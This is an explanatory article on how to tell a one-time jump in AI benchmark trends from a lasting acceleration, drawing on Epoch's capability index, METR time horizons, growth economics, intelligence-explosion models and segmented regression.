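# Telling a one-time jump from a lasting speed-up in AI capability trends

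## What is the difference between a jump and a faster rate of progress?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by testing each new trained system, or model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, on a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) and plotting its score against its release date. Over the past few years, the best models' scores have risen in roughly a straight line, which forecasters extend to predict how later models will score. Occasionally a new model scores well above the line. Progress may then have jumped once and returned to its old pace, or the pace itself may have increased. The two cases can look much the same on a chart for the first few months, but after a couple of years they lead to very different levels of capability.

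### The frontier record

Most new models are not meant to be the best in the world. On 18 September 2024 Alibaba released a family of coding models, the smallest of which scores 87 on the index of Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results. OpenAI's o1-mini, released six days earlier, scores 137. A trend line through every release would largely reflect how many small, cheap models companies published each month.

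So analysts usually keep only the frontier record, which consists of the models that each scored higher than every earlier one. This amounts to taking a running maximum of the scores in order of release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this rule by default, and METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, has used it too. Here is how it works out for some of the strongest models of 2023 and 2024, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

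| Release date | Model | Score | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | yes |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | yes |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | yes |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | yes |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | yes |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | no |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.8 | no |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | yes |
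| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | yes |

Llama 3.1-405B outscored every earlier model but one, so it did not set a record. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and o1-preview missed the record by less than a point.

The highest score so far never falls, and it rises in steps. GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A straight line fitted to the record smooths over these steps, so some points will lie above it even when the underlying trend hasn't changed. One such point is therefore weak evidence of a jump or a faster rate. The scores are also uncertain. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude 3 Opus's score runs from 122 to 129. Chance partly decides which models set a record, and those that do are more likely to have scores that happened to come out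 a little high.

More frequent model releases can also be mistaken for faster progress, because they put more data points in the same stretch of time. Epoch AI checked for this by repeating its analysis on a daily version of the record, with values filled in between releases, and its main conclusions held.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a trend over several years requires a score that stays informative for that long, which a single benchmark doesn't provide. Epoch AI explains that bad and terrible models both score 0%, very good and superb models both score 100%, and models now move through the range in between too quickly to show a long-run trend.

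Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks instead. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating.

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, on the same scale, and another for its slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

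expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% above that point and falls towards 0% below it, so the curve is S-shaped. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with capability 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should get 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

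Nobody observes capability or difficulty directly, so Epoch AI's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. This is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose models A and B both took an easy benchmark, while B and C both took a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, so the software can place A and C on one scale.

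The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither a score of 140 nor a pace of some number of points a year means anything by itself. Epoch AI points out that relative changes in slope are meaningful, because stretching the scale multiplies every slope by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The slope ratio is the rate of progress after a change divided by the rate before it.

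Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability had risen roughly linearly over time. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method didn't build in the linear trend.

The index has weaknesses that affect any claim about a change of pace. A single score can't capture every ability, and in the index's data Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a visual one. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests. Because the software fits all the data jointly, a model's score may shift when new results come in for other models, so a slope calculated from scores published in spring isn't strictly comparable with one calculated from scores published in autumn.

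### The time horizon

METR measures AI capability in time, a unit people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person about a second, such as judging which file probably contains a password. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and the longest task takes around 30 hours. Skilled people spent more than 2,500 hours in total on timed attempts at most of the tasks, and AI models then tried the same tasks. For each model, the paper fits an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

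People often misread time horizons. GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes describes how hard the tasks are, and GPT-5 usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours, since the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

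Charts of time horizons normally use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Suppose the horizon doubles every year, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. On an ordinary scale, the first step is 1 hour tall and the last is 8, so the early years look flat and the latest year always looks like a sudden surge. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, so steady doubling is a straight line. This scale suits the data because METR found that, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, steady doubling fitted far better than growth by a fixed number of minutes a year.

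Whether progress is getting faster depends on the scale used to measure it. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate gains more minutes each year than the year before, even though its doubling time hasn't changed. For time horizons, a faster rate means a shorter doubling time. A jump means the horizon is multiplied once by some factor and then goes on doubling at the same rate as before.

A steady climb in capability scores and a steady doubling of the time horizon are roughly the same trend. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

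### Two worlds that look alike after six months

If an index stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year, a one-time jump of 5 points would raise it to 105 today and leave the pace at 10 points a year. A faster rate of progress would leave the score at 100 today but raise the pace to 20 points a year.

| Time from today | No change | 5-point jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| today | 100 | 105 | 100 |
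| 3 months | 102.5 | 107.5 | 105 |
| 6 months | 105 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 year | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| 2 years | 120 | 125 | 140 |

The "no change" column shows the old line, which is the trend fitted before the change and extended past it for comparison. Today's date is the breakpoint, the date at which a fitted trend is allowed to change. The jump is a **level shift**, a one-time rise after which progress continues at the old rate on a higher, parallel line. The doubled rate is a **slope change**, so the gap above the old line keeps growing.

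Six months after either a 5-point jump or a speed-up of 10 points a year, the best model is at 110, 5 points above the old trend line, so someone who looked only at that day's score could not tell which had happened. After two years, the gap is still 5 points if there was a jump, but 20 points if progress sped up. The gap after a jump stays the same size, while the gap after a speed-up equals the difference between the old and new rates multiplied by the time elapsed.

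Measured in time rather than points, the jump is worth six months of ordinary progress, so capability stays six months ahead of the old schedule. If the rate doubles instead, the lead grows by one year every year.

A real change can also combine a jump with a steeper slope. Or the speed-up may be temporary, with the rate doubling for six months and then dropping back. In the example, that would leave the score 5 points above the old line, and from then on it would follow the same path as after the jump. The rate may also keep rising because each gain in capability helps produce the next, which is what people mean when they say that progress compounds.

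### Reasoning models

The best-documented candidate for this kind of change is OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the same day, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's description of models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever tended to lead to good results. Willison noted that, along with the gains, the models cost more and respond more slowly, because they write out a long stretch of working that the user pays for but doesn't see.

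The label "reasoning model" is a bit loose. Epoch AI cautions that developers changed several things within the same few months: they used more reinforcement learning, spent more computing power on each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. Any before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these changes. Sorting the models also involves judgement. Epoch AI counts seven named models from the transition as reasoning models, along with every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

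The four steps from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record by 3.8 points in fifteen months. Then o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points at once, and o1 added 6 more three months later. The data from those first months fit a two-stage jump about as well as a faster rate. With much more data, Epoch AI later found some of each.

### What depends on the answer

The difference matters most obviously in forecasts. The index that starts at 100 reaches 150 in 5 years on the old trend, 4.5 years with the jump, and 2.5 years with the doubled rate. It reaches 200 in 10, 9.5 and 5 years, respectively. The jump shortens the wait by six months however distant the target is, while the doubled rate halves it.

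For the same reason, an error in the level of a trend shifts the dates in a long forecast by a fixed amount. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and got a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) somewhere between late 2028 and early 2031. If they had overestimated every horizon by a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, that date would be about 23 months later at their pace of one doubling every seven months. An error in the doubling time would shift the date more the further away it was.

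Ho and colleagues showed that, because of such a change, extrapolating the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. People now often disagree about what comes next because they disagree about which kind of change is happening. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, describes the faster growth of time horizons as real but temporary. It predicts that growth will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the possibility that the acceleration compounds instead, and concludes that a naive extrapolation would then put superintelligence less than a year away.

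Safety rules now depend on this distinction too. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, one threshold depends on whether the rate of progress has doubled, which the policy defines as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one. On the imaginary index, that is 20 points in twelve months. Either a doubled rate or a single 10-point jump on top of the usual 10 points would produce that total, but after a jump, the next year would bring 10 points again. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, and one year's total isn't enough to determine that.

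## What should happen after each kind of change?

Once the record has risen above the old line, the gap to watch is the record score on a given date minus the old line's score for that date. Each kind of change has its own formula for how the gap should develop, where t is the number of years since the change and g is the old rate of progress (10 points a year in the worked example).

### Five paths for the gap

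The rise may be no more than an outlier. A model does unusually well, perhaps because the tests happen to suit it, and later models turn out no better than the old line implied. The record can't fall, so it stays flat while the old line climbs towards it:

gap = J − g × t, until it reaches zero

J is the height of the initial rise. A 5-point outlier is still 2.5 points above the earlier trend after three months, and the gap is gone after six. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for a year, which is the kind of flat stretch expected after an outlier, although a real slowdown would look the same.

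After a jump, the gap stays at J.

A speed-up takes the rate from g to some higher rate h, and the gap opens at the difference between them:

gap = (h − g) × t

If the speed-up ends after T years, the gap stays at (h − g) × T from then on.

With compounding, the rate itself keeps rising. Suppose it starts at h and grows by a factor m every year. Adding up the progress made at this rising rate, and subtracting what the old rate would have produced, gives

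gap = h × (m^t − 1) / ln m − g × t

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the rate starts at 20 points a year and rises by half each year, the first year brings 20 × 0.5 / 0.405 = 24.7 points instead of 10, which leaves a gap of 14.7.

| Path | Gap after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point outlier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-point jump | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rate doubles for one year | 5 | 10 | 10 |
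| Rate doubles for good | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Rate starts at 20 and rises by half each year | 6 | 15 | 42 |

At six months, four of the five paths lie within about a point of one another, and the scores aren't nearly precise enough to separate them. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude 3 Opus, for example, spans 7 points. A jump opens a 5-point gap on the first day, while a doubled rate widens the gap gradually from zero, but the chart can hide this difference because models are released at intervals. If the rate doubles just after one record and the next record comes six months later, the chart shows a 5-point gap appearing all at once.

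An error in the estimated old rate can also mislead the analyst. If the true rate was 12 points a year and the analyst estimated 10, the gap between actual and projected scores will grow by 2 points a year even though nothing has changed.

After a year the jump starts to stand out, with a gap of 5 points against 10 or 15 for the other kinds of change. A lasting speed-up and a temporary one still look identical, because they follow the same path until the faster rate stops. More data from the first year wouldn't help, so an analyst has to wait or argue from what is causing the gains. By the end of the second year the gaps are 0, 5, 10, 20 and 42, and fairly rough scores would be enough to tell most of them apart.

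### Level effects and growth effects

Economists have argued over the same distinction for decades, using national income instead of test scores. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that the growth theory of the 1940s seemed to imply that a poor country could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saves and invests. Solow thought this implausible, and the model he built in the 1950s assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. A country that permanently saves more then grows faster only until it reaches a higher path of output per worker, after which it grows at the old rate. In the model, long-run growth in output per worker depends only on technological progress.

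In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, Lucas (1988) used "level effect" for a change that moves the path up or down without altering its slope, and "growth effect" for one that alters the slope. Saving more has a level effect, so a thrifty society ends up "wealthier than an impatient one, but it will not grow faster".

Lucas also showed how easily a level effect can pass for a growth effect. Suppose a country removes trade barriers that were reducing its output by 5%, and the benefit takes ten years to come through. Growth is then about half a percentage point higher for a decade, and anyone looking only at those ten years could mistake this temporary speed-up for a lasting one. Half a point is a large difference, since US output growth stayed within half a point of 3% a year over any sizeable stretch between 1909 and 1957. The adjustment can also be slow. With Lucas's estimates for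 the US, the economy takes about eleven years to close half the distance to its long-run path.

By the late 1980s a newer family of theories held that some policies do change the slope permanently. In the simplest of them, the AK models, output rises in proportion to capital with no diminishing returns, so a country that permanently invests more also permanently grows faster. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) tested this by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of US income per head from 1880 to 1929 and extending it to 1987. The line was too high by only about 5%. So either nothing since 1880 had permanently raised US growth, or whatever did happened to be offset by other changes.

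Yet several supposed causes of permanent growth had changed a lot. From the early 1950s to the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from just over 4% of GDP to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the US, while growth rates, if anything, fell. Jones then estimated the effect of a lasting one-percentage-point rise in the investment rate in rich countries. Growth increases at first, but the extra growth disappears after about six years, leaving output per head 1.1% to 1.2% higher than it would have been. Growth may also encourage investment, and after allowing for that, he estimated that the extra growth lasts at most eight to ten years. Japan had a much larger temporary speed-up after the Second World War, when its growth rate jumped and then declined slowly over the following decades.

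Annual growth is so erratic that even a century of data left doubt about whether the average rate had changed. Jones's 95% interval for the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. Growth averaged 1.81% a year in the earlier period, so on that comparison alone the rate could have doubled.

Later work disputed his conclusion. *A Defense of AK Growth Models* uses data going back to the 19th century and finds that investment rates and growth rates do move together. *Is there endogenous long-run growth?* covers up to 100 years for the US and 160 for the UK. When it accounts for both taxes and public capital, it usually rejects the view that policy has no permanent effect. The changes at issue in AI are far bigger than half a percentage point, so they are easier to see, but the capability data cover only a few years.

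### When progress feeds on itself

Jones objected even more strongly to theories in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of US scientists and engineers in research and development rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, but productivity growth showed no upward trend. Jones instead assumed that each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

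Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply an equation of this type to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Whether progress compounds depends on where the effort comes from.

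Suppose first that people supply the research effort. For simplicity, set λ and β both to 1, so that A is the running total of all research done, and let research effort double every year. On the old path, A goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If effort is permanently doubled, for instance by a tool that doubles every researcher's output, each year's additions double and A goes 1, 3, 7, 15, 31. A triples in the first year, but by the fourth it grows only 2.07-fold, close to its old rate of doubling every year. It is 1.5 times as high as on the old path after one year, 1.75 times after two and 1.88 times after three, and the ratio never exceeds 2. The permanent doubling of research effort therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, and its long-run effect is a jump in the level of A.

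The outcome can be different if AI systems do the research themselves, because effort then rises with A. If E is proportional to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress compounds. If they are equal, A grows by a constant percentage, which is a straight line on any index that tracks the logarithm of A. If λ is smaller, growth fades, even though AI is doing all the research. So the existence of a feedback loop doesn't settle the matter.

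Chan and colleagues express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to compound. They take estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, and average them to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months, and progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. But the evidence is thin, and one of the 90% intervals for r runs from 0.73 to 2.09. At 0.73, with β still at 1.01, progress would fade because each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the last.

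If the central estimates held indefinitely, A would become infinite after 19 months, because the ever-shorter doublings would add up to a finite time. But Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress meets physical and computational limits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares such growth to exponential growth, which often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity, as when dA/dt equals A × log A. A could reach infinity only if the time needed for one trip around the loop, from better AI to better research to better AI again, shrank towards zero.

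The compounding condition gets stricter if AI labour can't replace everything else that research needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the return from cheaper AI labour and the return from AI that can do more of the tasks, and finds that the smaller of the two decides whether growth accelerates. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where labour is a poor substitute for computing power. Extra AI researchers then soon run out of useful work, and progress compounds only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without any AI.

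Compounding also takes a long time to recognise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish it from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, at an average rate that stays constant under steady growth and rises with each improvement under compounding. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, and knows the starting rate, when any acceleration would have begun and how strong it would be. With the same λ and β, and a 5% chance of error either way, the observer needs nine improvements if each one doubles capability. That takes about 17 months on average, and by then less than two months remain, on average, before capability in the model reaches infinity.

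If each improvement adds only 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, but they arrive in about 6.6 months, leaving about ten months to spare. Many small advances give an earlier warning than a few large ones. Outsiders who see only a handful of major model releases a year, and who don't know the old rate exactly, are worse off than this observer. Li and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They also prove that a fixed delay in putting improvements to use prevents the blow-up. With a three-month delay, growth still accelerates enormously, but A stays finite at every date.

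### The old rate depends on the scale

After a one-time jump, progress may return to its old rate on one scale but not on another. Suppose 5 points on an index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when the ECI launched. If the index gains 10 points a year, the horizon doubles twice a year, so a horizon of 1 hour today grows to 4 hours after one year and 16 after two. A 5-point jump today would raise the horizon to 2 hours at once, and it would then reach 8 hours after one year and 32 after two. The gap between the two paths stays at 5 points on the index, but in hours it grows from 1 to 4 to 16, which looks like compounding.

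Steady progress can also look like a temporary speed-up. Suppose a benchmark follows the ECI's S-shaped curve, with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.2, and models' capability starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year. Their expected scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The yearly gains are about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points, even though capability rises at a constant rate.

Jumps and kinks remain jumps and kinks when one scale is converted smoothly into another. The conversion multiplies the speed of progress at each level by its steepness at that level. It multiplies the rates just before and just after a kink by the same number, so if the rate doubles at the breakpoint on one scale, it doubles there on the other. Further from the breakpoint, the conversion can bend the straight lines on either side. After a jump, the models are at a higher level, where the conversion may be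 steeper. This is why the jump in the example doubles the rate in hours per year but leaves the rate in index points unchanged. Gradual acceleration has no kink to preserve, so a curve that bends upwards on one scale may be straight on another.

The conversion must be smooth. If an index runs out of easy tests at some level and relies above it on tests that separate models more finely, the index will have a kink at that level even if progress is steady.

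Measuring the gap in time avoids much of this problem. The lead from the 5-point jump is six months whether the chart shows hours, points or logarithms, because converting the scale changes the heights on the chart but not the dates.

This works only if everyone extends the old trend in the same way. Suppose the horizon is 1 hour and is growing at about 1.4 hours a year. Someone who extended that pace in a straight line would expect 2.4 hours a year later. Steady doubling every six months gives 4 hours, so that person would report a speed-up when the old trend had continued. METR's finding in favour of steady doubling is the main reason to extend the doubling trend instead.

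## How does a regression separate a jump from a steeper slope?

The formulas for the gap treat scores as exact, but real scores contain errors. A regression copes with this by estimating the jump and the change in slope together, from all the readings at once. Statisticians call the usual form segmented regression:

y = a + b·t + d·D + g·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is the score at date t, in years, T is the breakpoint, and D is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it. Before the breakpoint, the formula reduces to the old line, a + b·t, where a is the height at t = 0 and b is the old rate (the g of the earlier formulas). After the breakpoint, two more terms apply. The coefficient d is the jump in the trend's height at T. The coefficient g is now the change in slope, so the new rate is b + g. Least squares chooses the four coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

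On the imaginary index that gains 10 points a year, a 5-point jump means d = 5 and g = 0, and a doubled rate means d = 0 and g = 10. Without the g term, the model allows a jump but no change in slope. Leaving out the d term instead gives a hinge fit, in which the two lines have to meet at the breakpoint.

The last term contains t − T rather than t, which changes what the coefficient on D means. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, compare the two versions, which are equally common in medicine. Both describe the same lines and give the same change in slope. Suppose an index starts at 100, gains 10 points a year and doubles its rate at t = 2, with no jump. From then on the trend is 120 + 20·(t − 2), or 80 + 20·t. In the version with plain t, the coefficient on D is 80 − 100 = −20, although the level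 never dropped. It measures the gap between the two lines at t = 0, two years before the slope changed. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* found 15 studies of medicine use that had described the coefficient on D in the plain-t version as the jump.

### Interrupted time series

Medical researchers use this regression to judge policies that nobody could test in a randomised trial. They follow an outcome before and after the policy starts, a design called an interrupted time series. Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002) work through a case from New Hampshire in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*. In September 1981 the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient a month. Among 860 patients who used a lot of medicine,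 the average had been steady at about five prescriptions a month. It fell at once by 2.6, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.16. The slope changed by only 0.026 prescriptions a month (standard error 0.019).

Eleven months later the state replaced the cap with a $1 charge, and this time the level and the slope both changed. A least-squares line through the monthly averages after that date starts at about 3.5 prescriptions, up from about 2.8 under the cap, and climbs by about 0.08 a month.

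To test whether d or g is zero, analysts divide the estimate by its standard error. If the true value were zero, the ratio would be beyond about 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues apply this test to hospital admissions for acute heart trouble in Sicily, where a ban on smoking in indoor public places took effect in January 2005. Admissions fell at once by 0.25 per 1,000 people, about three standard errors. The change in slope was 0.001 a month with a standard error of 0.005, so they found no evidence of a gradual effect.

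That is weaker than it sounds, because the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from −0.009 to +0.011, and the old slope was about 0.01 a month. The data are therefore compatible with a rise that had almost stopped and with one that had doubled its speed. Researchers often drop a term that fails the test anyway, as Wagner and colleagues did in New Hampshire, which left only a jump in their model. Anyone who did this with AI scores a few months after a change would forecast a return to the old rate only because there were too few readings to show a different one.

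*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends choosing the shape of the change before looking at the outcome data, based on what researchers know about how the policy works. Picking whichever shape fits best makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. The original investigators of the smoking ban expected a jump, because the acute effects of second-hand smoke wear off quickly.

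### How many readings it takes

Wang and colleagues give the standard error of the change in slope, which can be written as

(standard error of g)² = σ² × (1/S_before + 1/S_after)

where σ is the typical error of one reading. Each S is the sum of the squared distances between the reading dates and their average date, so it grows quickly as a series gets longer. Suppose an analyst has quarterly readings for three years before the breakpoint, with σ = 2, about the precision of Epoch AI's score for Claude 3 Opus. The formula above and the matching one for the jump give these standard errors:

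| Time since the breakpoint | Readings since | Jump (points) | Change in slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 2 years | 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

After six months, neither a 5-point jump nor a doubling of the rate from 10 to 20 would stand out. The doubling is nearly three standard errors from zero after one year and seven after two, when the jump has only just passed two and a half. A longer history would barely help, since about 97% of the uncertainty about g after one year comes from the four new readings.

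van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, found the same pattern in simulated school tests. The chance of detecting a jump depended mostly on how many pupils took each test, while the chance of detecting a change in slope depended on the number of test dates. Published rules of thumb ask for six, eight or twelve readings on each side of the breakpoint.

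These calculations assume that each reading's error is independent of the last. Errors are often correlated, and standard errors that ignore the correlation are then too small. The frontier record has this problem by construction, because it can't fall. *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) describes an example from global temperatures. In a simple fit, warming speeds up from about 0.015°C a year before 2015 to 0.021°C a year after. Once the fit allows for correlation between one year's error and the next, the speed-up is no longer statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

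There is also no agreed way to correct for correlation between neighbouring errors. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, re-analysed 190 published series with six methods. Any two methods gave different verdicts on significance in 4% to 25% of cases, depending on the pair. In series with fewer than about twelve readings, the methods tended to estimate a negative correlation, so a short series can't be relied on to show whether its errors are correlated.

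### Testing both terms together

Testing d and g one at a time can miss an obvious change. Suppose the four readings in the first year lie well above the old line, by 4.25, 5.5, 6.75 and 8 points. The regression gives a jump of 3 and a change in slope of 5, but with the standard errors in the table, neither estimate is significantly different from zero.

A bigger jump followed by a flatter line fits these readings almost as well as a smaller jump followed by a steeper one, so the errors in d and g are negatively correlated (−0.76). A joint test avoids this problem by checking whether d and g could both be zero. The analyst fits the data with and without the two terms and compares the sums of squared errors, divided by σ². Here, adding the terms lowers the sum by 12.8. If nothing had changed, the drop would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so a change of some kind is nearly certain.

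The threshold of 6.0 comes from the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each added term. For a single term it is 3.84. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows that the one-term version holds for a change in slope at a known date, whatever the height and slope of the old line. When σ itself has to come from the same readings, analysts use

F = ((E₀ − E₁) / 2) / (E₁ / (n − 4))

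where E₀ and E₁ are the sums of squared errors without and with the two terms, and n is the number of readings. All these thresholds assume that the analyst fixed the date beforehand, and searching for the best-fitting date makes them too lenient.

### Differences between successive readings

The simplest check needs no regression. Subtract each reading from the next one and look at the gains. With a steady 10 points a year, every quarterly gain is 2.5, and a change just after the second reading gives the following pattern:

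| Kind of change | Successive quarterly gains |
|---|---|
| 5-point jump | 2.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Rate doubles for good | 2.5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Rate doubles for six months | 2.5, 5, 5, 2.5 |
| 5-point outlier | 2.5, 7.5, 0, 0 |

After a one-time jump, gains return to their earlier size, while a lasting speed-up makes every later gain larger. AI models come out at irregular intervals, so each gain has to be divided by the time since the previous model.

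The check is better at finding jumps than at measuring slopes. If each reading has an error of 2 points, the difference between two readings has an error of about 2.8, more than the 2.5-point difference between a gain of 2.5 and a gain of 5. Averaging several consecutive gains helps, but the middle readings cancel, so the average depends only on the first and last. A regression uses every reading. A single reading that is too high by chance also raises one gain and lowers the next by the same amount, so a large gain is weak evidence until the next gain is known.

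### What a hinge fit does to a jump

Many published trend analyses use a hinge fit because a line with no gap looks natural. If the real change was a jump, a hinge fit can represent it only as a faster rate.

The size of the error can be worked out exactly. Suppose a long record has pinned down the old line, and let s be the time since the breakpoint. After a pure jump the gap above the old line is J at every reading. The hinge fit describes the gap as g × s, a line that starts from zero. Least squares then gives

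g = J × (sum of s) / (sum of s²)

For many evenly spaced readings over a time W, the average of s is W/2 and the average of s² is W²/3. So

g = J × (W/2) / (W²/3) = 1.5 × J/W

A 5-point jump therefore appears as an extra 15 points a year after six months, which would be a rate two and a half times the old one, although the rate hasn't changed at all. The false slope is 7.5 after one year and 3.75 after two. (With only four readings the factor is 1.33 instead of 1.5.)

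Refitting as the window lengthens is a useful test, because a real change in slope doesn't shrink like this. The extra slopes below come from hinge fits to the five paths described earlier, with exact scores and a fixed old line.

| Path | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point outlier | 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5-point jump | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Rate doubles for one year | 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
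| Rate doubles for good | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rate starts at 20 and rises by half each year | 11.6 | 13.4 | 17.7 |

If a jump and a steeper slope happen together, the hinge fit gives the true change in slope plus 1.5 × J/W, where J is the size of the jump and W is the number of years of data after it. Estimates from two windows of different lengths are then enough to separate the jump from the change in slope. Suppose the estimate is 17.5 points per year after one year and 13.75 after two. Doubling the window halves only the part due to the jump, so the drop of 3.75 is half of that part, which was 7.5 after one year. The jump is therefore 5 points, and the true change in slope is 10 points per year.

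The old line must stay fixed while the window grows. If the analyst fits all the data afresh each time, the line before the breakpoint tilts upwards to meet the higher readings, and the false change in slope becomes

1.5 × J × (1/W − 1/L)

where L is the length of the record before the breakpoint. With three years before and one year after, a 5-point jump gives a false extra slope of 5 instead of 7.5. With equal lengths before and after, the false change vanishes, but the fitted old rate is 3.75 points a year too high when both are one year long. With one year before and two after, the hinge fit even shows a slowdown of 3.75 points a year.

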